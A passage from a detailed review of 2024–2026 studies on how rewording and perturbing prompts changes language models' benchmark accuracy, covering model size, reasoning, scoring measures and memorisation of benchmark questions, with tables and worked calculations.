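Dividing by the number of right answers also introduces a bias, because more of a weak model's right answers are lucky, and lucky answers rarely stay right through 20 rewordings. The effect can be estimated on MMLU, where guessing scores about 25%. GPT-OSS-20B lost 71% of its right answers there and Mistral-7B lost 74%. Excluding the expected number of lucky guesses changes these figures to 69% and 64%. Across all eight models, the corrected figures range from 64% to 80%, with no clear relation to accuracy. Stronger models therefore have a large advantage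 on GSM8K, where answers are numbers and hard to guess, but none on MMLU.

These results don't isolate the effect of model size, because the models differ in ability for reasons that have little to do with size. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B are about equally large, yet on GSM8K Qwen lost 68% of its right answers and Mistral lost 94%. The largest model, Granite-34B-Code, lost 97%, but IBM built it for programming and it scored near the bottom on all three benchmarks.

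Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, offer a comparison within one family that uses the more useful denominator. They trained small models to reword factual questions, rewarding them when a reworded question kept its meaning and Qwen2.5-3B got it wrong. They then counted losses only among questions that each tested model had answered correctly in the original wording. These are the results on SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions:

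| Model | Right in the original wording | Lost to one rewording | Lost to at least one of five | Lost to at least one of five from a larger rewording model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21% | 30% | 71% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23% | 30% | 66% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26% | 23% | 57% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% | 33% | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 10% | 25% | 26% |

Larger Qwen models had smaller losses, but the comparison is biased against the 3B model because the rewordings were designed to make it fail. On two other sets of questions, the benefit of size disappeared when the larger rewording model wrote the questions. On one of them, PopQA, all three Qwen models lost about 82%.

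Training can make a model less sensitive to wording without changing its size. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on reworded questions paired with the right answers, the share of questions it answered correctly under every rewording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it answered correctly under at least one rewording fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. The model became more consistent, apparently without learning many new facts.

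A third approach divides accuracy on reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did this for 15 commercial models that used tools to complete tasks, and capped the ratio at 1. They report that robustness generally improved with model size, but that larger models were often less consistent when they repeated an identical task. Like average accuracy, the ratio doesn't show gains and losses that cancel out.

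### Twenty chances to fail

Worst accuracy also depends heavily on the number of rewordings. If a model has an independent 5% chance of failing each rewording, the chance that it gets 20 in a row right is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

The model would answer every rewording correctly for only 36% of the problems, even though it got 95% of individual rewordings right. A failure rate of about 4.5% per rewording would be enough to produce GPT-OSS-20B's 60% loss on GSM8K. Real failures are not independent, because some problems are much more fragile than others, but the calculation shows how a low failure rate on individual rewordings can produce a very low worst-case score.

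Thakur and colleagues drew random subsets of their rewordings to test how the number used affects the share of problems found to be unstable. With the full set, 67.2% of problems flipped at least once. One rewording revealed 30% of those problems, five revealed 74% and ten revealed 93%. The measured share of unstable problems would therefore rise from about 20% with one rewording to 67% with the full set, even though the models stayed the same. (The paper gives about 13 rewordings per problem here but 20.2 elsewhere, and does not explain the difference.) More paraphrases also reveal more flips in models that grade robots' work from images, but *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* reports that a modest number finds most of the flips a larger set would.

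The number of rewordings tested can change which of two models looks more robust. In Yu and colleagues' table, DeepSeek-V3 lost slightly more answers than Qwen2.5-3B to one rewording (33% vs. 30%) but far fewer to the worst of five rewordings of each question (46% vs. 71%). DeepSeek-V3's failures must have been concentrated on fewer questions than Qwen2.5-3B's.

Average accuracy changes much less. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, found that paraphrasing GSM8K changed the average accuracy of 14 recent models and settings by between +1.0 and −2.5 points. They also changed the stories while keeping the numbers and the calculation, for example by turning a plague infecting people into a rumour spreading. Two people checked each of these problems. Accuracy on them fell by 2.6 to 6.8 points, even though the selection process favoured versions on which a separate group of models had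 disagreed.

Another option is self-consistency, which *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) defines as the chance that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produce the same answer. If a model gets 19 of 20 wordings right, its self-consistency is about 0.9, while worst accuracy counts the question as a failure. Self-consistency doesn't steadily fall as more wordings are added. On a medical benchmark, Ganesh and colleagues found that changing the structure of the prompt barely moved Pythia-12B's accuracy from 28% but changed its chosen option on half of the questions. Because the model got most questions wrong, many of those changes were probably from one wrong option to another.

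BenchDrift also lacks a baseline of repeated runs with the same wording. Thakur and colleagues collected one reply per wording and had the models always choose the most probable next token, a setting they say removes random variation. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, used the same setting but sent each question ten times. On college mathematics, GPT-4o answered 44% of the questions correctly every time and 88% at least once. On an easy logic task, the figures were 99.6% and 100%.

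Atil and colleagues suspect that the variation comes from methods that speed up models by processing many requests together. An 8B model that they ran on their own machines without such methods gave identical replies. Thakur and colleagues ran their models with vLLM, which processes requests in batches. Their models also reasoned at length, and Atil and colleagues found that answers were less stable when models did so. Some of the flips may therefore have nothing to do with wording.

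### Which rewordings do the most harm

Thakur and colleagues also calculated how often each kind of rewording made a correct answer wrong, and how often it made a wrong answer correct.

| Kind of rewording | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the problem into a series of smaller questions | 48.9% | Not among the top eight |
| Writing the problem like a computer program | 41.2% | 21.6% |
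| Writing it with mathematical symbols | 25.3% | 20.1% |
| Adding whitespace | 11.7% | Not among the top eight |

Losses were lowest, at 19.6%, when the rewording was about as long as the original. They rose to 28.9% for shorter versions and 34.7% for versions more than twice as long. Losses were also less common when the model had given high probabilities to the tokens of its original answer, but it still lost 18.5% of the right answers it was most confident in.

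The kinds of rewording that were most harmful for one model tended to be the most harmful for others, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Thakur and colleagues conclude that fragility is a property of the rewording, not the model. Cao and colleagues had earlier found almost no universally bad wording. Even among the three Llama-2 models, the same paraphrase was the worst for all of them in only 2% of cases. Both findings can hold because Cao and colleagues compared individual paraphrases of a request, while Thakur and colleagues averaged each kind of rewording over many problems. For example, splitting up a problem could usually be harmful for every model even if the hardest version of a particular problem differed from model to model.

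The models may agree because some kinds of rewording often damage the problem, which would make every model do badly on them. In the paper's main example, Phi-4 fails the book problem after BenchDrift turns it into a series of questions, and replies that there isn't enough information. The paper prints a shortened version of the reworded problem, which contains none of the books' thicknesses. If the full version also omitted them, Phi-4 was right. Turning a problem into a series of questions is the most harmful kind of rewording in the ranking. The ranking also includes removing content and adding ambiguity, which are hard to do without changing the problem.

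GPT-OSS-120B was supposed to catch such cases, but no human checked its decisions or the marking. Thakur and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models in the supporting roles. When Mistral Large did both the checking and the marking, the average share of problems lost fell from 45.9% to 36.2%. The order of the tested models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.99), so the ranking seems more reliable than the size of the losses. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among language models doesn't establish that people would agree with them.

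In a small check, Yu and colleagues had at least three graduate students judge each of 500 reworded questions. The students accepted 83% of the first rewordings, while the language model that filtered the rewordings accepted 87% on the full set. A gap of a few points matters when a single bad rewording counts against a problem. If 5% of BenchDrift's accepted rewordings were faulty, and the faults fell at random, 64% of problems with 20 rewordings would have at least one faulty rewording.

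Qwen3-8B's results also look wrong. It scored 48.0% on GSM8K, while the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.6%. In another of the paper's examples, it fails to work out the cost of four apples and two oranges when the prompt states the prices and the formula. Perhaps its replies ran too long and were cut off, or the marking model misread them. Either problem would cause flips that have little to do with understanding the question.

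According to the guide to the published code, *BenchDrift*, IBM based BenchDrift's categories on changes that had already altered models' answers, and uses them to find rewordings that are likely to expose weaknesses. Because these rewordings are not a sample of what users write either, the losses probably overstate what ordinary differences in phrasing would cause.

### A "scaling law" about one model

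Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, also link better performance to lower sensitivity, and call the relation a scaling law. In AI research, that term usually refers to how performance changes with a model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. They varied the task but tested only one answering model, Qwen-plus, so their result doesn't show whether model size matters.

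They took 12,000 instructions, such as requests for code or stories, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword each one ten times, making 132,000 prompts in all. Two of the ten versions were ordinary paraphrases. The others added irrelevant background, changed the style, made the request vaguer or introduced typing errors. A third model, Grok 4 Fast, scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction, Xie and colleagues calculated the mean of the 11 scores and their standard deviation, and fitted the line

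mean score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation.

The standard deviation accounted for 70% of the variation in mean scores. However, the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the same 11 scores, and no score can exceed 100. If all 11 answers score 90, the mean is 90 and the standard deviation is zero. If one fails and scores 35, the mean drops to 85 and the standard deviation rises to about 16. With a second such failure, the mean drops to 80 and the standard deviation rises to about 21. On a test where most answers score near the maximum, occasional failures would therefore make the mean fall as the standard deviation rises, whatever the reason for the failures.

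The 70% figure may also overstate how generally the relation holds. Xie and colleagues split the instructions at the median of each measure and found 3,247 with an above-median mean and a below-median spread. There would be about 3,000 if the two measures were unrelated, and roughly 4,900 if a correlation this strong held across the whole range. A minority of instructions with very low means and very wide spreads may largely determine the fitted line.

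Xie and colleagues then compared the words in that group of 3,247 with those in the other instructions. They concluded that technical terms and explicit commands make prompts more stable. However, the heading on their chart of these words labels the group highly sensitive, while the caption labels it highly robust. A follow-up experiment gives better evidence. A program added technical terms and explicit commands to prompts for six kinds of task, and the spread of scores fell in all six. For code, the spread fell from 13.0 to 7.7 while the mean score rose from 77.2 to 83.2.

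For creative writing, the spread fell from 9.1 to 4.3, but the mean also fell, from 78.9 to 72.6. The mean fell less for medical questions. Lower sensitivity therefore does not always mean better answers. The added words also narrow the task. In one example, a request for a function that sorts a list becomes a request for one that uses QuickSort. Answers vary less partly because the new prompt allows fewer acceptable ones.

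## Commercial and open models under the same changes

Thakur and colleagues tested only open models, none with more than 34B parameters. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and two universities, applied the same set of changes to six open models and two commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It used six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA and four others on school science, common misconceptions, mathematics and logic.

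### Fifteen changes in four groups

- Word-level changes damage the text of the question. They add typos or extra spaces, split words, run them together, or delete common words such as "of" and "to".
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added text is a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, change the words, the sentence structure or whatever GPT-4o chooses.

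Some of the word-level changes are heavy. The default settings gave each word a 50% chance of a typo and inserted up to ten extra spaces after about one character in ten.

Romanou and colleagues count a question's meaning as preserved if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. They used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions altered in the four riskiest ways (typos, deleted words, merged words and split words), and it rejected only five. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's verdicts matched theirs 94% of the time. Annotators also rated the paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5.

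In *perturber*, Tran (2026) describes an IBM tool that makes many of the same changes. Llama-3.3-70B judged that only 74% of the tool's word-level changes kept the meaning, but the sample was small, and keeping the same meaning is a stricter test than keeping the same answer. The check by Romanou and colleagues shows that the questions remained answerable, but not that they remained equally easy, since typos can make a question harder to read without changing its answer.

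### Larger models in a family usually lose less

For each of four groups of changes, Romanou and colleagues report the drop in accuracy under the most harmful change. Their overall figure averages these four drops. The last column below gives the average drop over all 15 changes, a milder measure calculated from their published scores. All drops are in percentage points, for prompts without worked examples.

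| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase | Average of the four | Average of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 | 2.3 |
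| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 | 4.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B's score fell twice as much as the 70B version's, even though it started lower. Part of this drop probably comes from the format of its replies. The models had to put an option letter inside a special tag, and when the prompt contained worked examples and quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, far below the score expected from random guessing.

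In the Qwen3 family, the 8B model lost more than the 4B model because of a single change, quotation marks around the prompt, which lowered its score by 16.5 points. Spaces and line breaks lowered it by less than two. Without the padding group, the average drop shrinks as the models get larger, from 3.7 points at 4B to 3.4 at 8B and 3.0 at 32B.

In Romanou and colleagues' results, scale reduces sensitivity to prompts but doesn't remove it. Every model lost at least six points under the worst word-level change, which supports their claim that the results challenge the assumption that scale removes this sensitivity. In both families, the largest model lost less than the smallest on either average. The reduction can be modest, however. Qwen3 32B has eight times as many parameters as Qwen3 4B, but its worst word-level drop was only about a fifth smaller.

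The choice of benchmarks also matters. On only MMLU, GPQA and the misconceptions benchmark, without paraphrases, scores dropped by an average of 8.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 7.1 for Llama 3.1 70B. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, dropped by 4.8 points, less than either Llama 3.1 70B or Llama 3.3 70B. Training also matters among models of the same size. A persona lowered the score of Llama 3.1 70B by 5.3 points, but that of the later Llama 3.3 70B by only 1.0.

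The paraphrases also allow a comparison between changing words and changing sentence structure. Apart from GPT-5, no model lost more than 1.2 points from either kind of change, and both Llama 3.1 models gained about two points from each. Seven of the eight models scored lower with changed structure than with changed words, always by less than a point. Kostić and colleagues found much larger losses from synonyms on MMLU, but their procedure also replaced terms in the answer options, while GPT-4o seems to have reworded only the question. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may also have made the questions easier by standardising the language.

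Size has a less consistent effect in models that read images. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, sensitivity to format fell with size in Qwen2.5-VL but rose with size in Gemma-3. The 48 formats tested differed only in the labels and punctuation of the answer options. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the gap between the published scores for the best and worst formats was 9.1 points, although the paper's text gives 7.1. Gemma-3 4B averaged only 34%, so a floor effect may have kept its gap small. The nano and mini versions of GPT-5.2 both had gaps of 4.2 points, although mini scored ten points higher on average.

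### GPT-5's unusual losses

Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest average drop of the eight models, and GPT-5's was twice as large. GPT-5 was also the only model that paraphrases clearly harmed, with drops of 4.6 to 5.7 points for all three kinds of paraphrase.

GPT-5's other results make this harder to interpret. It lost at least 3.5 points under 12 of the 15 changes, including extra spaces around punctuation, which lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. Only the three kinds of padding left its score nearly unchanged. Memorised questions could explain a loss on paraphrases, but not the four points GPT-5 lost when a persona or an emotional phrase was added to the original question. Such a uniform loss could also arise if GPT-5's original and padded runs differed from the other runs in some setting. Much of the apparent sensitivity would then come from comparing scores obtained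 under different settings. Each score comes from a single run, so the published averages can't show whether this happened.

The loss on paraphrases also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues repeatedly resampled their six benchmarks, the 95% interval for this loss ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and on the original questions it scored slightly below Qwen3 4B. The instructions allowed every model to reason in writing before answering, and the Qwen3 models may have done so at greater length. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how GPT-5 performs at its normal settings. GPT-5 was the most stable of the five models Yu and colleagues compared.

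OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of these models, so neither result can add to the comparison of models by size. Together, though, the results show that a strong commercial model isn't necessarily more stable than an open one.

### Dividing the variation between questions and wording

In Tran's example, replacing words with easily confused ones changed around fifty answers in each model on a set of science questions, but average accuracy hardly changed because the gains and losses cancelled out. To capture such changes, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of a model's right and wrong answers into the part due to differences in difficulty between questions and the part due to differences between wordings of the same question.

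Suppose a model answers two questions in four wordings each:

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share right | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

For results that are either 1 or 0, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of 1s. Six of the eight answers are right, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The part due to wording is the average of the variances within the two questions, (0 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.125. The part due to difficulty is the variance of the two shares, 1.0 and 0.5. Each is 0.25 away from their mean, so this part is 0.25² = 0.0625. The two parts add up to the total:

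0.1875 = 0.0625 + 0.125.

Wording therefore accounts for two thirds of the variance, a share that Romanou and colleagues call the brittleness score. In their results, the score was roughly half for most of the open models, large and small, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They take this as further evidence that sensitivity to wording persists at every scale.

The score is a poor way to compare models of different ability because its denominator changes with accuracy. For example, two models might each have 10 unstable questions out of 100, which they answer correctly in half of the wordings. The stronger model always gets the other 90 right, while the weaker one always gets 45 of them right and 45 wrong.

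| Model | Accuracy | Total variance | Variance from wording | Brittleness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.025 | 53% |
| Weaker | 50% | 0.25 | 0.025 | 10% |

The two models are equally unstable, but the stronger one appears five times as brittle. A model that guesses on every question also gets a high brittleness score, because no question is consistently easy or hard for it. Models at 8B and 70B could therefore have similar brittleness scores but quite different amounts of instability.

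The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks. Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models now do so well on these tests that the remaining differences between them come mainly from wording. That may be true of MMLU, but GPQA is much harder, and guessing by the weaker models seems at least as likely an explanation there.

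They also compared the rankings of the six open models before and after each change. A single change altered the order in 63% of cases, but this counts any swap, including one between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which started less than two points apart. Quotation marks and line breaks disturbed the order most. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average rank correlation with the original order was 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks, compared with 0.87 for changed words and 0.84 for changed sentence structure.

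### Two changes at once, and step-by-step reasoning

Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on MMLU questions with pairs of changes. Two changes usually lowered accuracy more than one did, and the worst pair lowered it by about 45 points. Applying the same two changes in a different order also affected the result. Real prompts often contain several flaws, so tests of one change at a time may understate the problem. But this experiment used only one model, which is unusually sensitive to quotation marks, and it doesn't show whether larger models lose less accuracy from combined changes.

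In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 answered with and without step-by-step reasoning. The changes to the prompts were typos, deleted common words and extra spaces. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Method | Original questions | Changed questions | Drop | Rise in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points | 35% |
| With reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points | 34% |

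Reasoning reduced the drop by 0.41 points, or about 15% (the paper gives 17%). Romanou and colleagues conclude that reasoning protects weakly against these changes. That may overstate its effect, since the changes increased the number of wrong answers by about a third with or without reasoning. The drop could be smaller with reasoning only because there were fewer errors to begin with. The comparison also left out questions where a program couldn't extract an answer from the reply, so it doesn't show whether reasoning prevents that kind of failure.

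Reasoning helped much more in Ok and Lee's experiment, where it halved the loss from placing a passage after the question. The difference makes sense if reasoning mainly helps a model combine information presented in an awkward order. Typos and deleted words damage the information itself, so the model has to reason from damaged text.

Romanou and colleagues also had GPT-5 score the quality of Claude's reasoning from 0 to 100. The changes lowered the average score by a little over two points, and correct answers tended to have higher reasoning scores. The researchers suggest that reasoning helps mainly when the changes leave it intact. However, GPT-5 was given the correct answers for scoring, so it may have marked some reasoning down because it led to the wrong option.

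### Tests on newer models

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger models. A search of late-2026 papers and system cards (the safety and capability reports that developers publish with new models) found no experiment that gave GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 the same benchmark questions in different wordings, though it may have missed one in a long system card.

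Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent direct test of wording, in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 (with reasoning switched off) and Claude Opus 4.8. They asked each model to answer 100 simple requests in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, three times for each wording, and counted the words with a program. The table gives averages for 11 models, leaving out two Gemini models because they almost never complied. The last row comes from a second round, in which the first wording scored 49.2%.

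| Instruction | Replies with exactly *N* words |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly *N* words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly *N* words." | 50.1% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than *N* words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than *N*." | 28.9% |
| "Use no word count except *N*." | 18.7% |

Negative phrasing can't be the whole explanation, because the double negative in the second row didn't lower compliance. In a further test on nine models, a longer positive sentence lowered compliance from 54.9% to 48.2%. Another positive sentence, with the number at the end, lowered it to 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for the "avoid" wording. Word order therefore seems to matter, although these sentences also differ in other ways.

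People had little trouble with the same instructions. Five annotators all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than *N* words" requires exactly *N* words, but this wording lowered the models' compliance by 12 points. The effect also depends on the task. When models had to reply in a strict data format, the "avoid" wording produced the highest compliance, 20.6%, compared with 13.1% for the positive wording.

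Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain instruction and fifth with "Use no word count except *N*". Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, fell from sixth to last with the "avoid" wording. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, the gap between Haiku's best and worst wordings was 24.3 points, compared with 1.3 for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. But when the task was to use a given keyword exactly once, neither model's score changed much. These results suggest that the larger model has an advantage in some tasks, but they come from a single pair of models that also differ in age and training.

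Two other papers cover newer models but change more than the wording. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) set the same reasoning task in formal and in scientific terms, and found larger effects in three Claude models, including Opus 5, than in three GPT models. Some of the Claude models had more room to drop because they scored higher on the formal cases. Opus 4.8 solved 100% of them and Sonnet 5 solved 92%, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each solved 73%.

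*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) measured how often models add unsupported qualifications when they edit text. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 0.77 under one prompt and 0.61 under another. When the researchers repeated a run, its rate changed by only 0.05, so the gap between prompts is probably not just noise. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 0.11 under both prompts. GPT-6 Astra was one of the strongest models of late 2026, and its writing style still changed noticeably with the prompt. The experiment didn't test whether its factual answers would change too.

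## Benchmarks whose wording models may have memorised

Most benchmark questions are public, so they may end up in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model may recall the answer to a familiar question without working it out, then fail when the wording changes. Larger models can memorise more text word for word. This might help explain why they lost more points when Kostić and colleagues reworded MMLU, although the floor effect accounts for much of that pattern.

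If this explanation is right, rewording questions should lower larger models' scores more than smaller models' scores, and should lower scores more on old benchmarks than on new ones. Scores should drop most on questions known to be in the training data. On questions that no model has seen, larger models' scores should not drop more than smaller models' scores.

The prediction about size is weaker than it looks, because a larger model also needs its memory less. Suppose a model has memorised a fraction *m* of a four-option test and would get a fraction *k* of those questions right anyway. If rewording makes the memory useless and the model guesses instead, its score falls by

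0.75 × *m* × (1 − *k*).

A small model with *m* = 5% and *k* = 50% loses 1.9 points. A large model with *m* = 10% and *k* = 85% loses only 1.1 points, even though it has memorised twice as much.

### A test for overfitting on MMLU

*Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) presents the Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector, which uses a language model to reword each benchmark question. A setting controls how freely the model rewords them. If the tested model does significantly better on the original questions, by McNemar's test, the detector labels it overfitted, meaning that it relies on features peculiar to the benchmark.

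Cohen-Inger and colleagues tested 27 open models, with 0.6B to 27B parameters, and five commercial models on MMLU. They report that mild rewording lowered scores by an average of 2.75%, with significant drops in over 80% of models. The 2.75% is relative to the original score, not in percentage points, and it seems to exclude the models without a significant drop. The average over all 32 models is about 2.4%.

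For the open models, they fitted this line:

relative drop in % = 1.30 + 0.61 × ln(parameters in billions).

Relative loss therefore rises by about 0.4 percentage points with each doubling in size. Most of this trend comes from the smallest models. The eight models under 4B lost 1.3% on average, the six 7B models 2.5% and the five models from 12B to 27B 2.8%. Four of these eight smallest models scored below 42%, so they had few points to lose before reaching the guessing level. However, one of them, Qwen2.5 1.5B, had the largest relative loss of all the models.

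The pattern also breaks down within families:

| Model | Original MMLU score | Reworded | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 39.3% | 39.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 53.0% | 51.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.0% | 64.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.7% | 67.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.9% | 65.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% | 72.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 81.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 86.6% | 84.3% | 2.7% |
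| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 88.4% | 2.4% |

In Qwen3, the loss rises with model size up to 4B and then falls. In both pairs of OpenAI models, the presumably larger variant lost less. Cohen-Inger and colleagues conclude that larger commercial models generalise better, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion about open models. In the Gemma family, however, the relative drop tends to grow with size, from 1.9% at 2B to 3.5% at 27B, but some of the published rows contain errors. Gemma 12B, for example, has a reported drop of 3.2%, although its reworded score is slightly above its original score.

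Their results on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, are harder to explain by memorisation. They describe GPQA as too new to have had much influence on training, yet four of the six models they tested on it scored significantly lower after mild rewording. Gemma 2B fell from 34.3% to 29.1% and Gemma 7B from 46.5% to 41.6%, relative losses of 15% and 11%, while both had lost less than 2% on MMLU. GPQA is small, and some of the scores look unreliable (one model scored 17%, well below chance). But if something other than memorisation caused these drops, it could also have caused the drops on MMLU.

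One possible explanation is that the rewording changed the meaning of some questions. Cohen-Inger and colleagues had a language model check that the meaning was kept, but it was not kept in at least one of the six examples they print. In that mathematics question, seven divided by the reciprocal of a number became seven divided by the number itself. In another example, "NOT a characteristic of bacteria" became "fails to represent a defining trait", and a real characteristic of bacteria need not be a defining one.

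A model can also depend on a benchmark's wording without having memorised any of its questions. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple statistical classifiers to predict the right answers on 19 benchmarks, mostly from counts of single words and word pairs. On some benchmarks the classifiers, which could not reason about the questions, did far better than chance. Some language models did better on the questions that the classifiers got right. Pacchiardi and colleagues call their evidence inconclusive, and their 19 benchmarks did not include MMLU. But a model could learn such cues from similar questions and lose them when the wording changes. A significant result from the detector therefore doesn't show that the model saw the test.

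### Six benchmarks paraphrased for 34 models

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (September 2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 questions. The questions came from MMLU and five other four-option benchmarks of science, common sense and reading. The answer options kept their wording and order, which avoids renaming terms such as "hierarchy of needs". The researchers tested 34 models, with 0.56B to over 100B parameters, and took as each model's answer the option number to which it gave the highest probability.

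They made 1,000 versions of each benchmark by randomly picking the original wording or one of the paraphrases for every question. On MMLU, 28 models scored higher with the original wording than with the typical mixed version, five scored about the same and one scored lower. Results on the other benchmarks were similar.

The size of the average loss is less clear. Average accuracy was 54% under both the first and the fifth paraphrase. On the original questions it was about 59% if each benchmark counts equally, but 55% if each question counts equally. The loss could therefore be between about one and five points, depending on which average the 54% represents. Models gave the same answer to all six wordings of a question in roughly 70% to 85% of cases.

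Paraphrasing the benchmarks hardly changed the models' rankings. Kendall's rank correlation between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark, which gives no sign that the strongest models ranked highly because they had memorised the text.

Lunardi and colleagues looked for memorisation by correlating each benchmark's release date with the number of models that did better on its original wording. The correlation was −0.33, so older benchmarks tended to have more such models, as we would expect if models had memorised the wording. However, with only six benchmarks, the correlation would have had to be stronger than about −0.81 to be statistically significant. They present memorisation as a conjecture, which seems right to me.

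Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, because all six benchmarks could have been in every model's training data. They appeared between April 2017 and September 2020, before any of the 34 models. A better comparison would include questions published after the models' training ended.

Another result from the study suggests the opposite. Lunardi and colleagues paraphrased the test questions and some of the questions that these benchmarks provide for training. Models are more likely to have memorised the training questions, because developers can use them openly, but answers varied in much the same way on both sets. The comparison was informal, so this is only weak evidence.

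They also compared accuracy with consistency, the share of questions that received the same answer in every wording. The two were positively correlated among models above 15B (0.79) but negatively correlated among smaller models (−0.51). The negative correlation may be mostly a floor effect. Six of the smaller models had almost identical scores of 22% to 27% on every benchmark, apparently because they chose the same option number nearly every time, which made their answers consistent regardless of the question.

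### Memory that survives a rewording

Both studies use rewording to stop models from answering from memory, although earlier work had shown that this may fail. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained models on reworded test questions and tested them on the originals. They trained the MMLU models for 16 passes through the reworded questions.

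| Model and benchmark | Before training | After training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, MMLU, only the question reworded | 45.3% | 88.5% |
| Llama-2 7B, MMLU, options reworded too | 45.3% | 82.0% |
| Llama-2 13B, MMLU, only the question reworded | 54.8% | 89.9% |
| Llama-2 13B, MMLU, options reworded too | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| Llama-2 7B, GSM8K | 14.6% | 86.7% |
| Llama-2 13B, GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% |

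The usual check for contamination, searching the training data for matching text, did not detect the reworded questions. The models had evidently learned something about each question that did not depend on its exact words. Wording still mattered somewhat, because both MMLU models scored 100% after training on the exact test questions but lower after training on reworded ones. The drop was smaller for the larger model, which is the opposite of what the memory explanation predicts.

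Real training data contains such rewordings too. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, contains many questions with the same meaning as test questions, even though the developers had tried to filter out duplicates. In a controlled experiment, training on such duplicates raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by up to 22 points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat. A model may therefore have already seen something close to a researcher's "new" wording, so a small loss in accuracy after rewording doesn't prove that the model is free of contamination. A large loss doesn't prove that it is contaminated either.

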